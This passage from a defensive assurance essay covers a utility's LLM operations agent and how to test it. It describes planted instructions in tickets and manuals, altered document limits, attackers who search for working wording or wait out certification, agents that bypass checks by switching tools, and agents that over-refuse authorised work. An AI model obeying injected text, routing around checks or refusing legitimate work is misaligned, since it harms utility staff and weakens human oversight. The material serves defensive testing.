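- ask the supervisor to confirm any session that can change settings.

Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model of their rules with a program that searches all sequences of actions up to a set length. The program found leaks without the rules and none with them. The researchers add that some safety-critical settings may warrant very limited autonomy or no agent at all.

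STPA takes a lot of time. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 ways for them to arise. Several research groups therefore use language models to help. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to that kind of tool and found that someone who tampered with the system description could steer the analysis. If a utility gives such a tool the same manuals its agent reads, an altered limit in a manual could end up in the utility's safety case.

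### The top claim for the example utility

The example utility's top claim could be that no text the agent reads can by itself cause a privileged action outside the requester's authority. Two terms in this claim need careful definition, because loose definitions would make it easy to satisfy.

"Authority" must mean permission for this specific job: one session of at most two hours, for the contracted vendor, on one transformer. The technician's general right to request sessions is not enough, because it would also cover the intruder's request. The requester of an overnight ticket is whoever wrote it.

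Text causes a session "alone" unless at least one check relies on information the text's writer couldn't change. If the supervisor approves a session after reading only the ticket, there has been no such check, and the ticket has in effect caused the session alone.

The table breaks the claim into six parts. The numbers are examples, and a real utility would set its own.

| Part | Sub-claim | Test | Who runs it | Result that defeats it |
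|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | The agent retrieves only current, approved passages, and ticket text never enters the document store | Alter passages and add old revisions in a copy of the store | Internal auditors | One altered or superseded passage reaches the model |
| Model | Planted instructions rarely change a tool call | Attack the agent through the utility's own manuals and tickets | An outside red team that the utility hires | More successes than the stated limit, or too many refusals of proper work |
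| Tools | The receiving systems refuse every call outside the job's permission | Send forbidden calls directly, without the model | Engineers who did not build the connection | One forbidden call goes through |
| Gate | A request passes only if its asset, account and duration match records that neither the agent nor a ticket's author can edit | Falsify everything the agent reads and leave the protected records true | Network and security engineers | One bad request passes, or there is a route around the gate |
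| Approver | Supervisors refuse at least 80% of bad requests | Insert test requests, some of them late in a shift | The safety department | The refusal rate falls below 80% |
| Recovery | Staff can stop the agent within 15 minutes and trace what it did within a day | An unannounced drill | Control-room and security staff | A missed deadline or an action nobody can trace |

The assurance case depends mainly on the tools and the gate, so a good score for the model can't make up for a failed tool test. If both sub-claims hold, hostile text can't produce an access request outside the job's permission, even when the model follows it completely. The model and the approver reduce harm within that permission, such as a session that the vendor is entitled to but doesn't need.

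The model's test, like AgentDojo, has to score legitimate work as well as attacks. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on authorised tasks that looked risky and unauthorised actions that looked routine. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks. Much of a utility's ordinary work looks risky, so an agent like this might pass a security test and still be of little use to technicians.

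The tool test should include failures. When a tool stops responding, an agent often tries another route, which may lack a check that the first one had. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes a system that keeps security requirements separate from the agent's plan, so that they still apply after a retry or a change of tool. For example, if a file needs a backup before any change, the system confirms that an identical copy exists rather than relying on a record that the backup tool ran. The utility's testers could switch off the access system's main interface partway through a request and check that the agent's next attempt faces the same limits.

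The result of the approver's test depends as much on what the screen shows as on the supervisor. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends that a confirmation describe the actual effect of an action. A supervisor can judge "Give this outside account control of transformer 14's fan controller until 4 p.m." much more easily than "Approve vendor support?"

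### False content and honest errors need their own claims

The altered bulletin leads to an inspection order that stays within the job's permission, so it doesn't contradict the top claim. The case therefore needs a second claim, that no single altered document can lead to work on equipment outside its safe limits.

To test the claim, engineers would change limits in a test copy of the document store by plausible amounts, such as from 60% to 80%, and follow each resulting order until something stops it. One unsafe order that reaches release would disprove the claim. Engineers should also delete conditions. If the bulletin's limit applies only on cool days and somebody removes that sentence, every remaining figure is still true, but the limit seems to apply every day. Huang uses a similar case, in which someone selects true facts to mislead, as an example of a failure that no existing check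 would find until somebody writes a requirement against it.

A third claim covers honest mistakes, such as a rating that an engineer copied from the wrong nameplate. Random sampling works here because nobody is trying to hide these errors. Field crews could photograph the nameplates of randomly chosen transformers during routine visits and compare them with the records in the maintenance system. The claim would fail if they found more errors than the utility had decided to accept. A single claim about "accurate documents" would hide the need for different checks, since signatures and access controls don't catch honest mistakes, and sampling would probably miss a single record changed by an intruder.

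### What a run of clean tests can prove

The formula for repeated attacks also applies to clean tests. If each trial fails with probability p, n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p this gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If 300 nameplates all matched, that would support a claim that fewer than 1% of ratings are wrong. A utility with 3,000 transformers could still have up to 30 wrong ratings. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the same claim would need about 47,000 trials.

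Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, builds on a 1983 paper about this bound and argues that tests with no failures are strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. For example, in *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, the gate allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios. The rule above gives an upper bound of 1.25% on the failure rate, and the paper's slightly more cautious formula gives 1.58%, so a perfect score is consistent with a true failure rate of about one in 63 attempts.

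Trials that share a task are often not independent. A thousand rewordings of the cooling-fan ticket, for example, are much closer to one independent trial than to a thousand. Huang's 456 runs were 114 tasks repeated four times. One rule applied in every run, and the agent never broke it. If all the runs were independent, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.66%, but Huang counts only the 114 tasks and gets 2.6%. *PACE* (2026), which tests another defence for agents, treats attacks on the same task as one group for the same reason.

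The number of trials that can be run also limits which claims are realistic. A test copy of the agent that handled one ticket a minute would finish 30,000 trials in three weeks. Testing supervisors with one request per shift, at two shifts a day, would take 41 years to reach the same number. If supervisors refused 80 of 100 test requests, their true refusal rate would probably lie between 71% and 87%. No practical test could show that human approval fails less than once in 10,000 times, so the case shouldn't depend on that claim.

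### Why the bound fails against an attacker

The formula applies to trials drawn at random from the conditions the agent will meet later, but an attacker searches for wording that works. If one ticket wording in a million defeats the agent, 30,000 random trials would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who found it could use it every time.

An attacker can also behave normally until certification. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no test ending at certification can rule out such an attacker, whereas continued monitoring with the power to revoke permission limits the harm.

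The utility should therefore base the top claim on limits that hold whatever an attacker writes. If the access system can't open a session longer than two hours, the utility doesn't need to estimate how often an attacker could use a ticket to persuade the agent to request 48 hours. The evidence is then a review of the code and settings, plus tests that the limit applies to every route to a session.

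For the model, the utility can report what a red team tried. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the number of attempts beforehand and publishing results for single attempts and for the whole sequence. It also recommends reporting how varied the attempts were and what the testers did after an early success. A useful result might read: "Six testers with contractor logins made 2,000 attempts over four weeks, could see the agent's replies, and obtained no session outside the job's permission." This would not show what more testers or more time would achieve, but a reader could judge whether a likely intruder would have more time or better access than the testers did.

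A clean result also means little if the testers couldn't have found a fault. Kaur shows that a test's value depends on how much its results differ between safe and unsafe systems. In an invented example, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a system, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in a fixed test for a rare harm. If it broke both kinds equally often, its result would not be evidence either way. A utility could check its red team by first giving it a copy of the agent with the safeguards switched off. If the team can't break that copy, its failure to break the real agent is very weak evidence of safety.

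The evidence for different safeguards must also be independent, for the same reason that two human reviewers need separate sources. If the gate misses 5% of bad requests and supervisors miss 20%, only 1% get past both when their failures are independent, but up to 5% do when both rely on the same register. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes separately certified layers and combines them with conditional probabilities:

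P(both miss) = P(gate misses) × P(supervisor misses, given that the gate missed)

Tests of supervisors should include bad requests that the gate has already passed. Huang's data include a case where two checks agreed but were not independent. A monitoring program and the benchmark's scoring both flagged 161 runs, compared with 93 expected by chance. But the monitor had learned from the benchmark's labels, so Huang counts them as one source of evidence.

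### Four stages of permission

An agent doesn't need the same freedom for every tool. The utility could place each tool at one of four stages and move it up only when the evidence supports the next stage. The thresholds below are also examples.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Before it enters | What sends it back or suspends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Search approved documents and cite them | The documents test passes, and searches respect each user's permissions | The agent cites an altered or superseded passage |
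| Draft | Fill in a form that a person checks and submits | In 300 varied trial questions, every answer names the right asset and revision | Staff submit drafts that contain planted errors |
| Submit with approval | File a request that a person approves in a separate system | The tool and gate tests pass, the red team has used its full budget without a breach, and supervisors refuse 80% of test requests | A forbidden call goes through, or refusals fall below 80% |
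| Act within narrow limits | Release listed low-risk orders, up to a daily maximum | The tests for false content and record errors pass without any help from an approver, and a recovery drill succeeds | An action nobody can explain, or a failed drill |

At the example utility, the switching proposal is at the second stage and the access request is at the third. The routine inspection order is at the fourth because it is released automatically, and the utility should move it back to the third until it has the evidence. The fourth stage might eventually suit a visual inspection from outside the fence, where a wrong order wastes a crew's morning, but not a job that switches off cooling. Switching proposals should probably stay at the draft stage permanently, since the system operator has to think through each step anyway.

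A tool may have to go back a stage even if the agent has done nothing wrong. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive the rule that if a model's abilities or autonomy exceed what the safeguards were designed for, the owner must either improve the safeguards or restrict the model. A new model that can find its way around an old access system would be a reason to move the tool back until engineers have repeated the tool tests.

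### What must trigger new tests

Huang defines a deployed agent as the combination of its model, standing instructions, documents, tools, permissions and surroundings, and notes that changing any of them may change its behaviour. Repeating every test after every change would be impractical, so the utility needs to decide in advance which changes affect which claims.

A new model version invalidates the red team's results, because the team tested the old model. The limits in the access system still apply after the change, which is another reason to base the assurance case on them. The supplier's contract should fix the model version and require notice of any change. The utility could also run a few hundred standard questions and old attacks every night, since a sudden difference in the answers may reveal a change the supplier didn't announce.

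A new tool requires a new hazard analysis, including what the agent could do by combining it with existing tools. For example, an agent that can read relay settings could leak them if it is also given a tool that sends email.

A new document source, such as a feed from a vendor's website, lets new people write text that the agent reads, so the utility has to repeat the document and model tests. It doesn't have to repeat them for a new revision of a manual from an existing source if the revision goes through the normal approval and indexing checks. The utility should also run tests after changes to permissions, automatic release or the approval screen, even though these changes don't alter the agent's own software.

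### Stopping the agent and tracing a bad document

If an engineer discovers in April that somebody altered a limit in the cooling bulletin in March, the utility has to stop further harm, find everything the false limit affected, and keep operating in the meantime.

Disabling the service account only stops new tool calls, so the shutdown procedure also has to include freezing the agent's pending requests, closing its open sessions and radioing any crews that have already left. The shift supervisor should be able to do all of this at night without calling the supplier.

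The utility can trace an incident only if it was already keeping the necessary records. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and giving the agent no write access to the logs. For each action, the log should hold the exact passages in the model's input, with their hashes and revision numbers, as well as the model version, the tool call, the gate's result and the approver's name. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) suggests an evidence ledger that also records where each claim was later used.

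With such a log, staff can search for the hash of the altered passage. In an invented example, they might find 140 answers, 12 drafts and six work orders that used it. They would call the crews on open orders first, then inspect the transformers where work has finished. The answers matter too, because a technician may have read the false limit and acted on it without using the agent again. Staff also have to search for copies of the passage in other documents, such as procedures or work-order templates written from the bulletin.

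The list will include some actions that the passage didn't influence, since the model may have read it but relied on something else. The utility should check them anyway, because nobody can reliably tell from the outside which passage led to an action. For the later investigation, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends Causal Analysis using System Theory, a companion to STPA for finding out why the whole system of controls allowed an incident.

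### Working without the agent

While the agent is off, technicians must search the manuals and planners must write work orders themselves. This is easy in the first month after deployment, but it gets harder as experienced staff leave and new staff learn the job with the agent's help.

One survey suggests that many organisations would struggle to work by hand for long. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The blog took the figure from a 17 November report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, and that report cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The blog doesn't give the survey's date, sample size or question wording. The 15% is not a share of the nearly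 70 participants mentioned in the summary of the coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, who took part in the coalition's own roundtables.

In the survey, "manual operations" probably means running a plant without its normal control systems, which is far harder than running a maintenance office without an assistant. The respondents also judged their own organisations, and people may misjudge an ability they have rarely used. The survey therefore can't show how many utilities could manage without an operations agent, but it does give a reason to measure this directly.

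The example utility could switch the agent off for one working day each month, without warning, and record how long staff take to find the right revision of a manual, raise a correct work order and arrange a vendor session. If those times grow from month to month, staff are losing the skill. The utility should also keep a current copy of the manuals that people can search without the agent or its index. Otherwise, if the index were altered, technicians would have no trustworthy manuals when they had to turn the agent off.
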